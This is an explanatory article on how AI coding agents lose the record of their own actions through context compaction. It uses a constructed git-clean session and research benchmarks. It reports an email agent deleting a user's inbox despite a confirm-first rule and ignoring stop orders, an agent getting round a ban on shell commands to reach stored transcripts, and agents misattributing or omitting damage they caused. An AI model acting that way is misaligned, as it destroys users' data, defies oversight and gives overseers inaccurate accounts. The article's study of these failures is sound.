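# How AI agents keep track of their own earlier actions across long sessions and context compaction

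## How a long-running agent keeps track of what it has done

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next until it has finished the task. People use agents to write and test code, sort email or analyse data. In an hour of work, an agent may edit dozens of files, delete others and run commands whose effects nobody watches. At the end, it writes the user a final report on what it did and what resulted.

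A language model carries nothing from one step to the next except the text it receives. It can report an earlier action only if its input still includes some text about that action, or if it looks for traces of it. In a long session, much of the earlier text drops out of the input.

### The loop and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps followed by a typical agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. For a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer prompt. The loop ends when the model returns a message and no tool call. By then the agent may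 have made many changes on the user's machine. The final message only describes these changes, which Bolin notes are often the main product of the work.

Because each query repeats the history so far, the prompt grows with nearly every step. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the context window is the most tokens a model can handle in one query. Some windows are now very large, such as Claude Fable 5's window of a million tokens, but harnesses still tend to stop short of the limit. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) point to "context rot", in which models tend to reason less well as their input grows, making the usable window smaller than the stated one.

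Records of the agent's own activity fill most of its context window. *CliffCompaction* (2026), which presents a method for shortening the histories of coding agents, found that tool results took up 56% of the tokens and tool calls another 28%. Saving space therefore means removing part of the record of what the agent did.

Session lengths vary widely. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions that 43 developers ran with Codex and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between September 2025 and June 2026. The median session contained 25 tool calls and the average one 101. One session in ten had at least 176 calls, and one in a hundred had at least 1,438.

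### Compaction and handoff

When the history nears a set threshold, the harness compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a shorter text, called the compaction summary, and the agent continues from there. In the version of Codex that Tirmazi and colleagues examined, the harness sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary, then replaces the conversation with the response. Claude Code first tries methods that take less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs. A second compaction works on a context that already contains the first summary, so it cannot restore details the first one dropped. Bolin describes a newer arrangement in which an OpenAI service returns a list of items that includes an encrypted block, which developers cannot read to check whether a particular action survived.

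Whatever writes the summary has to guess which details the agent will need later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a wrong guess gives no warning. No error appears during compaction, and the agent's later behaviour is consistent with the faulty summary because every later step follows from it.

Harnesses commonly store the transcript, which is the full sequence of tool calls and results. The agent could in principle work from a fresh summary of the transcript at every query, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that for an 800,000-token session, having Claude Fable 5 write a new 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Deployed agents instead carry the compacted version forward.

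Of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 9.7% went through at least one compaction, and those that did averaged 3.7. The researchers inferred compactions from sudden drops of at least 64,000 tokens, so they missed smaller ones. The figure is much higher for intensive use. *Agents for Everyone* (2026), an account of a four-hour workshop, reports compactions in the work of 32 of the 37 active participants. That is a share of people rather than of sessions. Most sessions are too short to trigger a compaction, but someone who works with an agent all afternoon will probably see at least one.

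Three of the workshop's participants used up their context, and the harness opened a continuation with a message saying that the earlier conversation had run out of context. This is a handoff, in which unfinished work passes to a new session or another agent that starts without the old context. The successor has only what the old session wrote down for it and what it can find by inspecting its environment.

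### A constructed session

The following session is constructed. No agent produced it, but every step in it is ordinary, and it will serve as the running example.

A user asks a coding agent to change an application and get its tests to pass. The project uses Git, a version-control system that stores successive states of a set of files. The project's ignore list keeps two files in the project directory out of version control so that nobody commits them by accident. They are `settings.local`, which holds the user's own configuration, and `dev.db`, a local database. The agent makes 140 tool calls during the session and delivers its final report through the last one.

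| Call | What happens | What the context then holds about the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | The agent runs `git clean -fdx` to get a fresh build. The command removes old build products, and also `settings.local` and `dev.db` | The command and its output, which names both files |
| 90 | Compaction turns 160,000 tokens into 8,000 | "cleaned the build directory" |
| 120 | Tests fail because the settings are missing. The agent writes a file of default settings | The same phrase |
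| 140 | The agent writes its final report | The same phrase |

The numbers are realistic. At 140 calls, the session is longer than average but not among the longest tenth in the *TraceLab* data. Its context grows to 160,000 tokens over the first 90 calls, or about 1,800 tokens per call. Zhu and colleagues measured average growth of 1,719 tokens per step in Claude Code and 1,838 in Codex, with slightly more than one call per step.

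The command at call 23 was also a reasonable choice. By default, `git clean` leaves ignored files alone. The `-x` option deletes them too, and Git's manual recommends it for testing a clean build, which is what the agent was doing. Build products are usually ignored, so a plain `git clean` would have left them in place. But the ignore list also covered two files that nobody could rebuild, and `-x` deleted them. Their deletion is a side effect, a change beyond the one the agent meant to make. A dry run with `-n` would have listed the files first, and `-e` with their names would have kept them.

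The summary at call 90 gives the command's purpose but not its effects. Thirty calls later, the agent finds that the application has no settings. It can't tell from its context whether it deleted the settings file or the file never existed, so it writes sensible defaults, which would be reasonable if the file had never existed. The user's configuration is lost, and no later call restores the database.

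### Three places to look for call 23

Someone who wants to know at call 140 what happened at call 23 can look in the context, in the environment or in a stored record. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, similarly separates an agent's retrievable memories from its audit records and from its effects on the outside world. Each of the three places has a gap, and in the constructed session the gaps overlap.

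Until call 90 the context contains the command and its full output. An agent that wrote its report at call 89 could have mentioned both files, provided that it picked two lines out of 160,000 tokens. Afterwards the context contains four words about the command. A gentler form of compaction might have done better, or might not. *CliffCompaction* keeps a short signature of each tool call and drops long results, on the reasoning that the agent can always repeat the call if it needs the result again. For reading a file that is right. For a deletion it fails, because a second `git clean` has nothing left to remove and prints no names. (The method does keep short results, so an output of a few lines would have survived it.)

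The environment is everything the agent acts on, which here means the files, the database and the version history. No summary can alter it, but it shows only the present state, which often could have come about in several ways. Programmers usually check for unintended changes with `git status`, which in this session shows nothing wrong. According to Git's manual, the command lists differences between the last commit and the staged files, differences between the staged files and the working directory, and untracked files that are not on the ignore list. `settings.local` and `dev.db` were never committed or staged, and they were on the ignore list, so they did not appear in the output even before they were deleted, and deleting them did not change it. If call 23 had deleted a tracked source file, `git status` would have shown the deletion.

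Adding the option `--ignored` makes Git list ignored files too, but only those that still exist. Someone with a listing from before call 23 could compare the two and see which files were gone, but without that earlier listing, there is no sign that any are missing. After call 120 even the comparison is less useful, because the agent's default settings file has the same name as the user's lost one, so `settings.local` is back on the list.

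Most agents already have a stored record, the transcript. Claude Code and Codex both log every session by default. According to Zhu and colleagues, the logs contain each tool call with its raw arguments and each result as raw text, all with timestamps. Entry 23 of such a log contains the command and the names of both deleted files, so everything the final report needs is on disk.

However, the agent reads the log only if the harness or an instruction tells it to, and in a log of 140 calls, it would have to know roughly what to look for. The log is also incomplete because it records what a command printed, which may differ from what the command changed. With the `-q` option, `git clean` reports only errors, so the entry would show a deletion but not the names of the deleted files. If a script removes temporary files without printing anything, the log shows only the script's name. No log of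 commands preserves the contents of `dev.db`, either. An action ledger is meant to fill some of these gaps. It is a separate record of state-changing actions and their effects that the harness keeps outside the model's context.

### Losing an action and losing an instruction

The best-known compaction failure of 2026 happened in February, when Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her main inbox. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that handles email and calendars. Ahmed (2026) reports in the Fortune article *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the agent deleted her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and that she ran to her computer to shut it down because she could not stop it from her phone.

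Yue herself blamed compaction. In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she wrote that the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she added. The press accounts rely on her posts and screenshots. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as unsure whether she had missed one. Compaction also does not obviously explain why the agent carried on after she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports. By her account, she gave those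 orders after the compaction that had removed her original instruction.

If her diagnosis is right, the agent lost an instruction but kept a record of its actions. When she confronted it, it answered that it had bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan. Her question had mentioned deletions, but not the number of emails or the archiving, so the agent must have gotten those details elsewhere, presumably from its context. It also claimed to remember her rule, but her question had just repeated the rule, so this is weak evidence that it did.

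The constructed session shows the reverse. At call 120 the agent still has its instructions and follows them, but it has lost the fact that it caused the problem it is now fixing. One bad summary can also cause both kinds of damage. In a trace that Chen and colleagues reproduce, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. After it finished the first file, compaction changed the task to removing the function everywhere. The summary omitted both the completed edit and the limit on the task.

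The usual remedy for a lost instruction does little for a lost action. An instruction is short and known in advance, so the harness can repeat it in every prompt or keep it in a file outside the conversation. The OpenClaw agent did roughly the latter afterwards when it wrote Yue's rule into its `MEMORY.md` file. Actions accumulate with every call, and the detail that matters about them may exist only in the output. Nobody could have written "deleted `dev.db`" into a file before call 23, because nobody knew it would happen.

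The two losses also differ in how easily the user would notice them. Yue saw her emails disappear and ran. The user in the constructed session is told that the tests pass and has little reason to look for a database.

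## Where the memory of an action gets lost

By call 140 of the constructed session, the agent has lost track of having deleted `settings.local` and `dev.db`. This could have four causes. The agent may not be using a record that is still in the prompt, the compaction summary may have omitted the deletion or described it wrongly, or no tool output may ever have shown the effect. The cause matters because a better summary won't help an agent that overlooks what is already in its prompt, and no summary can keep a fact that never reached the transcript.

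Working backwards from the step where the agent went wrong shows how it lost track of an action. If the exact prompt for that step contains the action and its effect, the agent had the record and did not use it. If the prompt lacks them, comparing the summary with the transcript shows whether the summary omitted the action or changed it. If the transcript lacks the effect too, the agent never observed it.

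| Loss | What the records show | How the agent behaves | Call 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the context but not used | The prompt contains the action and its effect | It repeats a call, or contradicts its own tool output | The tests fail before call 90, and the agent writes default settings with both file names still in its prompt |
| Dropped from the summary | The transcript contains the effect, the summary does not | It redoes work, searches again, or repairs damage without asking where it came from | The summary names neither file |
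| Distorted by the summary | The summary contradicts the transcript | It acts on the wrong version without checking | The summary says "build directory", but the command also removed files outside it |
| Effect never observed | The transcript does not contain the effect either | It shows no sign until something breaks | With the `-q` option, the output names no files |

In the actual session, the fault is in the summary, which omits the names of both files and distorts what the agent did. The transcript names both files, so the output did show the effect. The prompt at call 120 contains only the phrase "cleaned the build directory", so the agent did not overlook anything.

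For this check, the harness has to keep a log of tool calls and every summary it put in the prompt. If a summary is encrypted, as it can be in Codex, a developer can't compare it with the log.

### In the context but not used

Agents repeat and contradict themselves even when the relevant history is in their context. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests this with runs in which an agent keeps making the same failing call. It recreates the situation after the third or sixth repetition, deliberately keeping the repetitions in the prompt, and has a model choose the next step. Some agents make the call again, and nothing in their reasoning suggests that they have noticed the repetition. Others switch to a different action but don't mention the repetition either, so a sensible next step is weak evidence that an agent knows what it has been doing.

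*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks. In the baseline, where the agent's history simply grows, agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash repeated an identical action in 28 to 29% of their runs. GLM's history sometimes overflowed its short context window, which may explain some of its repeats. The strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a different problem. They sometimes gave a wrong answer after their own tools had returned the right value. This happened in 32% of a sample of their wrong answers, and a rule-based count put it at 25% of all their wrong answers. The models may have forgotten the right value, or they may have seen two candidate values and chosen the wrong one.

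Agents seem more likely to repeat a call when several turns have passed since the first one. *MEMTRACK* (2025), a test in which agents follow a project across chat, tickets and code, found about 20% redundancy and a tendency to fetch the same information again after three or more turns. In one run, an agent based on GPT-5 opened the same ticket at its 8th and 25th calls, and in another it read the same file at its 9th and 17th. Some repeats are reasonable, however. The same model listed unread chat messages twice in one run, which makes sense if new ones may have arrived.

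Coding agents also repeat actions. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) cites Bouzenia and Pradel's analysis of 120 runs by three agents, in which the same sequences of operations kept reappearing within a single run.

Giving an agent its earlier result again may not stop it from repeating a call. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, proposed at least one repeated call in 69.8% of tasks. The share was 71.3% when a blocker refused such calls and returned the earlier result. Training the model on its own recoveries from such loops lowered the share to 13.6%, which suggests that the repetition came more from habit than from a lack of information. Showing an agent selected parts of its history can also work better than showing all of it. Agents using *CarryOn* (2026), which selects the parts to show, made 10.1% fewer tool calls and completed more tasks than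 agents with the full history.

Redundancy figures often count more than forgetting. A judge in *CARE-PO* (2026) considered 61.0% of a 9-billion-parameter model's calls removable, but that includes searches that were irrelevant the first time. Counting only exact repeats is stricter, but it can miss a failure to recall an earlier action, such as call 23. If the tests had failed at call 60 and the agent had responded by writing default settings, it would have overlooked the explanation even though the names of both files were still in the prompt. A count of repeated calls would not include this mistake, because writing a new settings file doesn't repeat an earlier call.

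### Dropped from the summary

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent still finishes its task after a summary has replaced its history. *Slipstream* is by a different team, whose lead author is also named Chen.

The benchmark has 200 tasks: 79 questions that require searching the web, 96 bug fixes in code repositories and 25 office-style jobs in a workspace of files and tools. A fixed agent does the tasks, using Claude Opus 4.8 for search and coding and GPT-5.5 for the workspace jobs. The researchers first ran the agent three times on each candidate task and kept only tasks that it solved every time and that took at least eight rounds. They then took one successful run per task and cut it at 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions.

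A second model compressed everything before the cut to about a tenth of its length, except the original instructions, which were kept in full. The agent then resumed from the state of the files at the cut, with the summary in place of the history. It could take only as many actions as the original run had taken after the cut. Twelve models wrote summaries for all 200 tasks, and the agent continued three times from each summary.

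On average, 56.7% of the continuations succeeded. The agent succeeded most often with summaries written by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%) and least often with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). With Opus 5's summaries, it completed 81.2% of the coding tasks and 62.0% of the searches, but only 40.0% of the workspace jobs, a figure based on 25 tasks.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read each history up to the cut and list what the agent would need to continue, about 28 items per task. It then checked each item against the summaries and found that they preserved 69.1%, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. It also labelled the errors, using six labels that can overlap.

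| Error | What is wrong with the summary | Share of failed runs that ran out of actions | Difference in repeated work (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | An important specific fact, piece of evidence or identifier is missing | 48.8% | +18.2 |
| Factual distortion | A statement contradicts the history | 35.2% | +7.4 |
| Premature commitment | An open hypothesis appears as a settled conclusion | 46.0% | −2.0 |
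| Lost resolution | A question the agent had settled is missing or open again | 3.6% | +14.2 |
| Progress or state loss | Finished work, pending work or test status is wrong | 44.6% | +13.8 |
| Constraint or goal distortion | A target or restriction has changed or disappeared | 24.3% | +1.5 |

The last column compares failed runs that had the error with failed runs that did not. Across all failed runs, the agent redid finished work in 54.8% of cases, and this was 18.2 points more common where the summary had a critical omission. (The figure for lost resolutions rests on few cases.)

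One of the coding tasks shows how an omission leads to failure. The agent had traced a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, and found the helper function it needed, `dmp_diff_in`, but had not edited anything before the cut. Four of the twelve summaries left out the function's name. After those summaries, the agent spent about four of its eight remaining actions finding the function again, and it failed every time. With the eight summaries that named the function, it succeeded four times.

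Summaries can also drop details that looked unimportant at the time. In one search for the name of a yacht, the right answer, "Seeker 1", appeared twice in results full of pages that the agent had dismissed as spam. Nine summaries dropped the name, three kept it as part of the spam, and the agent never searched for it. The two file names in the output of call 23 also looked unimportant at call 90, when they were two lines from a routine clean-up and no test had yet failed because of them.

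### What the repository remembers

Average success in coding rose from 64.0% at the earliest cut to 86.1% at the latest, while in search it fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. Later cuts meant longer histories in both, so length alone can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues attribute it to where the progress is stored. A coding agent's edits are in the files, where it can find them again, but a search agent's candidates and rejected leads exist only in its context.

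They tested this by having the agent continue without the history or a summary. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, and the summary rows are averages over the twelve models.

| What the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: original repository, no history | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Coding: changed repository, no history | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding: changed repository and a summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
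| Search: no history | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search: a summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |

An agent that restarts from the original repository does worse at later cuts because it has fewer actions left. At the latest cut, an agent that continued from the changed repository with no record of its earlier work still completed 71.9% of the coding tasks. Adding a summary raised that by 14 percentage points, but gave no improvement at the earliest cut. The SymPy case is consistent with these results, since the agent had found the function but not yet used it, so the repository contained no record of the discovery.

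A coding agent can use the repository as its memory of edits and new files, but not of call 23, because deleting an ignored file leaves no trace there.

Uncommitted files don't show who changed them, either. In a user's project, the user may have changed or removed a file, rather than the agent. The benchmark avoids this problem because each coding run starts from an untouched repository in which only the agent works, so any difference from the original is the agent's doing. When the agent resumes with a summary, a message also tells it that its earlier work is already in place.

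The coding score depends only on whether the tests pass, so side effects like the one at call 23 don't lower it. The constructed session ends with passing tests, so the benchmark would score it as a success if the agent stayed within its action budget.

### How far the benchmark's figures can be trusted

The fall from three successes out of three to 56.7% probably overstates the harm from compaction. A task that the agent solves 80% of the time has about an even chance of passing the screening (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so the agent would occasionally fail some of the selected tasks even with its full history. A control run would continue from the same cut with the full history and the same number of actions, but Chen and colleagues report no such runs. They rely on the screening, where a run could succeed with more actions than the run that later set the budget. The benchmark would count the same performance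 as a failure.

More than nine in ten failures in every category came from running out of actions. A deployed agent that repeats some work usually finishes late and costs more, but in the benchmark it fails. The results are therefore a better measure of how much a poor summary slows an agent down than of how many real tasks it would cause to fail.

The benchmark is severe because its summaries are so short in absolute terms. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens before compression, so cutting them to a tenth left a few hundred tokens for each summary. Few harnesses would compact a history that short. The ratio itself is less unusual, since many deployed summaries keep less than a tenth of the history, and the one in the constructed session keeps 5%.

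The error analysis is correlational. It covers only failed runs, so it can't show whether successful runs had fewer errors. A complicated task could also produce both a worse summary and more repetition, without one causing the other. GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the labels and was also one of the twelve models that wrote summaries, although it could not see which model wrote each summary. It judged the agent's behaviour without seeing the summary, which removes one source of bias. The researchers checked a subset of the labels by hand but don't report a rate of agreement. The 18.2 points are consistent with what happened in the SymPy task, but they don't measure how much repetition an omission causes.

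### How much a summary keeps

The length of a summary depends little on how much it has to cover. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four open models summarize histories of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. The input grew 48-fold, but the average summary grew only about threefold, from 981 tokens to 3,015, so its length fell from 47.9% of the input to 3.1%. The researchers conclude that asking for more detail makes little difference, though one model's summaries of 96,000-token inputs grew from 0.8% of the input to a still small 4.2% when the prompt asked for a very detailed summary.

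Summaries of the same history also differ from run to run, and they differ more when the history is longer. The researchers summarized each input ten times. At 4,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the summary's length was 20 to 34% of its mean, depending on the model, and at 96,000 tokens it was 43 to 172%. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical content, pairs of summaries averaged between 0.65 and 0.83 for the short input and between 0.47 and 0.62 for the long one.

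Dividing the history into blocks and summarizing them in parallel kept more of it, up to about half with the smallest blocks. A judge model also found more of the information needed to answer questions in the longer summaries.

These histories consisted of encyclopedia passages and conversations, and the four models are weaker than those behind current coding agents, so the percentages may not carry over to a session full of tool calls. The variation between runs still matters for diagnosis, because repeating the compaction of call 90 may produce a summary that mentions `dev.db` when the agent worked from one that didn't. Finding out what information the agent had therefore requires the stored summary.

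### Repeating from doubt

Sourati and colleagues also ran their seven models with a stricter form of compaction, in which the agent carries only a short working memory and rewrites it after every step. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23%. Most of their repeated actions fetched again what a rewrite had dropped, but 14% checked a value that was still in memory, so repeated work alone doesn't prove that a summary dropped something.

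GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 repeated themselves for a different reason. In 81% of cases they were checking a value that their memory still contained. On one set of business questions, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs with compaction reached 100 or more model calls, while none did without it. In one run, GPT-5.5 had recorded the right answer by its ninth call and then spent about 300 more actions verifying it. Telling the two kinds of loop apart requires checking what the memory held at the moment of the repeat.

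Compaction had a small effect on accuracy on average. Gemini and GLM lost 1.2 points, and the two GPT-5 models gained 0.3. The three models that were already best at keeping track lost 2.0 points.

Individual models showed clearer gains. GLM gained 7.1 points on tasks where its full history had overflowed its context window, the situation compaction is designed for, although the difference from its other tasks was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 gained 6.4 points on the business questions, which is harder to explain because the gain appeared on short tasks as well as long ones.

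On those business questions, most models kept 92 to 100% of their computed values through each rewrite, far more than the 69.1% of items that survived in *CompAct-Bench*. The two figures count different things, and the working memory had a set place for computed values but none for deleted files.

### Distorted by the summary

Distortions are rarer than omissions but can be harder to notice, because the agent sees no gap. In one search task from *CompAct-Bench*, the agent had to identify a school formed by a merger in the 1990s. Just before the cut, it had found a candidate that matched two of the clues but conflicted with two others. In the original run, it kept looking and found the right school 31 actions later. One summary, however, presented the candidate under the heading "Answer Identified". After reading that summary, the agent made a brief check and submitted the wrong answer as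 its second action.

A summary can also keep a fact but lose what the agent decided about it. In another search, the agent had rejected an article because it had eight authors and the question required seven. All twelve summaries recorded the eight authors, so a test that only counted facts would have scored them alike. Three also recorded the rejection, a fourth listed the mismatch without suggesting another check, and all four led to the right answer. The other eight left the article open as a candidate. After five of those, the agent used up all 39 remaining actions, many of them on re-checking the article or following leads close to it.

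The phrase "cleaned the build directory" has a similar fault. It describes what the agent meant to do and gets the scope wrong, since `settings.local` and `dev.db` were not build products. An agent that reads it has some reason to believe that its clean-up didn't affect the settings. A vaguer phrase, such as "ran a clean-up command", would have been less informative but also less misleading.

### Effects that never reached the transcript

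If call 23 had run with `-q`, neither a longer context nor a perfect summary would have helped, because the transcript would not have shown what the call changed. Detecting this kind of loss requires a record of the environment from before the action, which can be compared with the environment afterward to find changes the transcript doesn't explain.

Part of call 23 falls under this heading because the output named both files but did not show their contents. The list of items in *CompAct-Bench* has the same limit, since the annotating model compiled it from the history and an effect that no tool output had shown could not count as lost.

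### The wrong cause at call 120

The wording of the summary also explains the mistake at call 120. According to the summary, the clean-up was confined to the build directory, so the agent assumes the settings file never existed and writes a default one. This is a misattribution, in which the agent treats damage it caused as something that was already there.

The sign of the lost memory here is that the agent replaces a missing file without establishing when the file went missing. The usual signs are absent, since the agent doesn't repeat a call or contradict anything in its context, and the tests pass afterwards. Searching the transcript for `settings.local` would lead it to call 23, but an agent that believes the file never existed has no reason to search.

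The repair then makes the true history harder to recover. The context now accurately records that the agent created `settings.local`, and any later summary may well keep that record because the step made the tests pass. A final report written from that context could list the new settings file among the agent's improvements to the project.

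## Testing whether an agent still knows what it did

Suppose the agent deleted `dev.db`, but its final report at call 140 doesn't mention it. A developer can't tell from the report alone whether the agent lost track of the deletion or considered it too minor to include. The developer can investigate by asking the agent about its actions, comparing its report with the transcript, or watching whether its later steps repeat or contradict earlier work.

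| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss | Call 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent | It can state the action when prompted | Whether it would have thought of the action unprompted | The agent can name neither deleted file |
| Compare the report with the transcript | The user learned of the action | Whether silence comes from forgetting or from choice | The report mentions neither file |
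| Watch later steps | The agent doesn't redo or undo its own work | Forgotten actions that no later step depends on | The agent repeats nothing, but replaces a file that it deleted |

An agent's final report depends on both what it remembers and what it chooses to mention. Even an agent with a perfect record of 140 calls would leave most of them out. A direct question removes that choice, so a wrong answer points to a gap in memory. But the question also helps the agent remember. An agent asked "Did you delete anything outside the build directory?" learns what kind of action to look for and may infer that there was one. An agent that could correctly answer a direct question about its earlier actions at call 119 might still write default settings at call 120, because nobody prompts it to remember then.

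*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap for facts about users. Agents had to fill in the missing values of a tool call from earlier conversations, without a question pointing to the relevant fact. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of filled-in values that were right with the share of needed values the agent found. The best retrieval method scored about 31 out of 100, and giving the agent the correct memories raised the score only to about 54. The study used the older Qwen2.5 models and did not test whether agents remembered their own actions.

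Developers who use both tests should collect the report first and ask the questions afterwards, because the questions would influence the report. If the agent can then describe a deletion that its report left out, better reporting instructions may be enough, but if it can't, it needs a better record of its actions.

### A test with planted actions

In an ordinary session, an agent can guess many of its earlier actions from the task. Planting unusual actions makes guessing harder and gives the developer a known list to score against.

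1. Write a task that makes the agent carry out a fixed set of actions, such as deleting, renaming or editing particular files. Give the files names that the agent couldn't guess later, and let some effects appear only in a command's output, as at call 23.
2. Force a compaction at a fixed point after the last planted action. Claude Code and Codex both have a `/compact` command, as *REMORY* (2026) notes.
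3. Copy the session, question the copy and then discard it. In the original session, the agent's answers would enter its context and help it in the next round.
4. Begin with an open question, such as which files it deleted, and then ask about particular files. Include some that it never touched.
5. Score each answer against the transcript, using a rule fixed in advance for how much detail counts. "I ran a clean-up" describes the command at call 23 but not its effect.
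6. Ask the same questions at the same point in a run without compaction, and repeat both versions several times, since summaries of the same history vary.

The developer should turn the agent's tools off during the questions. Otherwise, the agent could read many of its edits from the files, as agents in *CompAct-Bench* did to recover much of their progress. A second round with tools on is still worth running because it shows what the agent can find out by checking.

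Telling an agent not to look back at the source is not enough to test what it remembers, so the source should be removed. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) had a Claude Code agent read ten invented facts, such as a code for a build freeze, from a file that was then removed immediately. The agent, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then audited 64 source files while the harness compacted its context 108 times. It had to include the ten facts in its final report and got all ten right.

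The score was invalid, however, because the agent had searched the harness's stored session files for the facts, although its instructions banned shell commands in every phase. Of the 108 summaries, 106 contained none of the facts. Saha discovered the search by tracing where the answers had come from. A developer should trace every correct answer the same way and keep the stored transcript where the agent can't reach it.

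### Counting false recall

Action recall is the share of an agent's earlier actions that it can state correctly. An agent could raise that share by claiming every plausible action, so a test also needs to count false recalls, which are claims of actions that don't appear in the transcript.

A model that forgets facts doesn't always misremember them. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test in which Claude's context held 2,000 pharmacology facts, compressed about 37-fold. Asked about 20 of them, Claude answered eight correctly and said the information for the other twelve was gone. The sample is small, though, and a model that gave wrong answers 10% of the time would still have about a one-in-eight chance of giving none in 20 questions.

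In a second long run, Saha saw the agent lose track of which files it had audited and begin to invent phases. The audit had 16 phases and 64 files, but the agent referred to "Phase 52: Files 203–206," skipped two real phases, and audited finished files again. The invented phases carried over through the summaries. In a pilot run, one summary included a claim that the agent had kept all ten facts, but it contained none of them.

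A wrong denial should also have its own category. If someone asks the agent at call 140 whether it deleted `settings.local`, "I have no record of what the clean-up removed" is a fair answer. "No" is false, and more likely to end the investigation. Neither answer counts as false recall, and a score that grouped both as "not recalled" would hide the difference.

### How recall falls with each compaction

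In an invented test, an agent carries out 40 planted actions. It recalls 38 of them before compaction, 24 after one compaction and 15 after two. The simplest model of this decline assumes that each compaction preserves the same share of what the agent could still recall:

recall = a × rⁿ

Here n is the number of compactions since the actions, a is recall before any compaction, and r is the share of recalled actions that survives each compaction. In the example, a is 38/40, or 0.95. The first compaction preserves 24/38 of the recalled actions (0.632) and the second 15/24 (0.625), so r is about 0.63.

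| Compactions | Actions recalled | Measured recall | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 24 of 40 | 60.0% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | 37.7% |
| 3 | not measured | not measured | 23.8% |

After a third compaction, the formula predicts that the agent will recall nine or ten actions. At this rate, recall halves about every one and a half compactions. Because n counts the compactions since an action, it can differ between actions in the same session. By call 140, the action at call 23 has been through only one compaction, and an action at call 100 has been through none.

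Suppose the agent lists 18 actions after the second compaction, including three that the transcript doesn't contain. Its recall is still 37.5%, but one in six of its claims is false, which the formula doesn't measure.

The close fit is weak evidence for the formula, because the example has only three points and the formula has two adjustable values. The sample of 40 actions is also small enough that, even if each action survived independently, a result of 24 out of 40 would be compatible with true recall from about 45% to 74%. The real uncertainty is probably greater because one summary usually affects whether many actions survive, so adding runs reduces it more than planting more actions in each run.

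A more basic reason that loss may not be constant is that the first summary tends to keep the kind of information that summaries favour, which a second summary will probably keep again. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ten generated conversations about software development. In each cycle, they compressed the context to about a sixth of its length and added roughly 60,000 tokens of new conversation. They then asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about facts from the original conversation.

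The model answered 90.1% of the questions correctly with the full conversation, 43.2% after one cycle and 36.8% after three. The first cycle cut accuracy by about half, while the next two each preserved about 92% of the previous score on average. If they had cut accuracy by the same proportion as the first, the model would have scored about 10% after three cycles, less than the 11.8% it scored with no context. Subtracting this 11.8% from each score makes the later losses somewhat larger in proportion, but still much smaller than the first.

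Accuracy also depended on the type of fact. After three cycles, it was 62.0% for the user's standing preferences and 31.5% for project-specific facts. A single r averages over such differences. An agent's record that it edited the main source file could last through many summaries, while the names of two deleted files could be lost in the first.

Loss could also speed up. *CliffCompaction* argues that when harnesses summarize earlier summaries, each compaction loses more than the last because the content being compressed is already incomplete. Or loss may not follow a smooth curve. In Saha's runs, every summary contained either all ten planted facts or none. Recall also rose during these runs, which the formula can't describe. The facts were missing from the first summary but reappeared in the 30th and 31st, after one of the agent's searches happened to bring them up again.

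An r measured with one model also doesn't carry over to another. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked three rules against cheating that agents read once at the start of a coding task. A compaction by GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Rules are easier to recognize as important than routine actions, so an agent that keeps the rules may still lose the record of what it deleted. For planning, recall measured after one, two and three compactions is more useful than a fitted curve.

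### Asking which files changed

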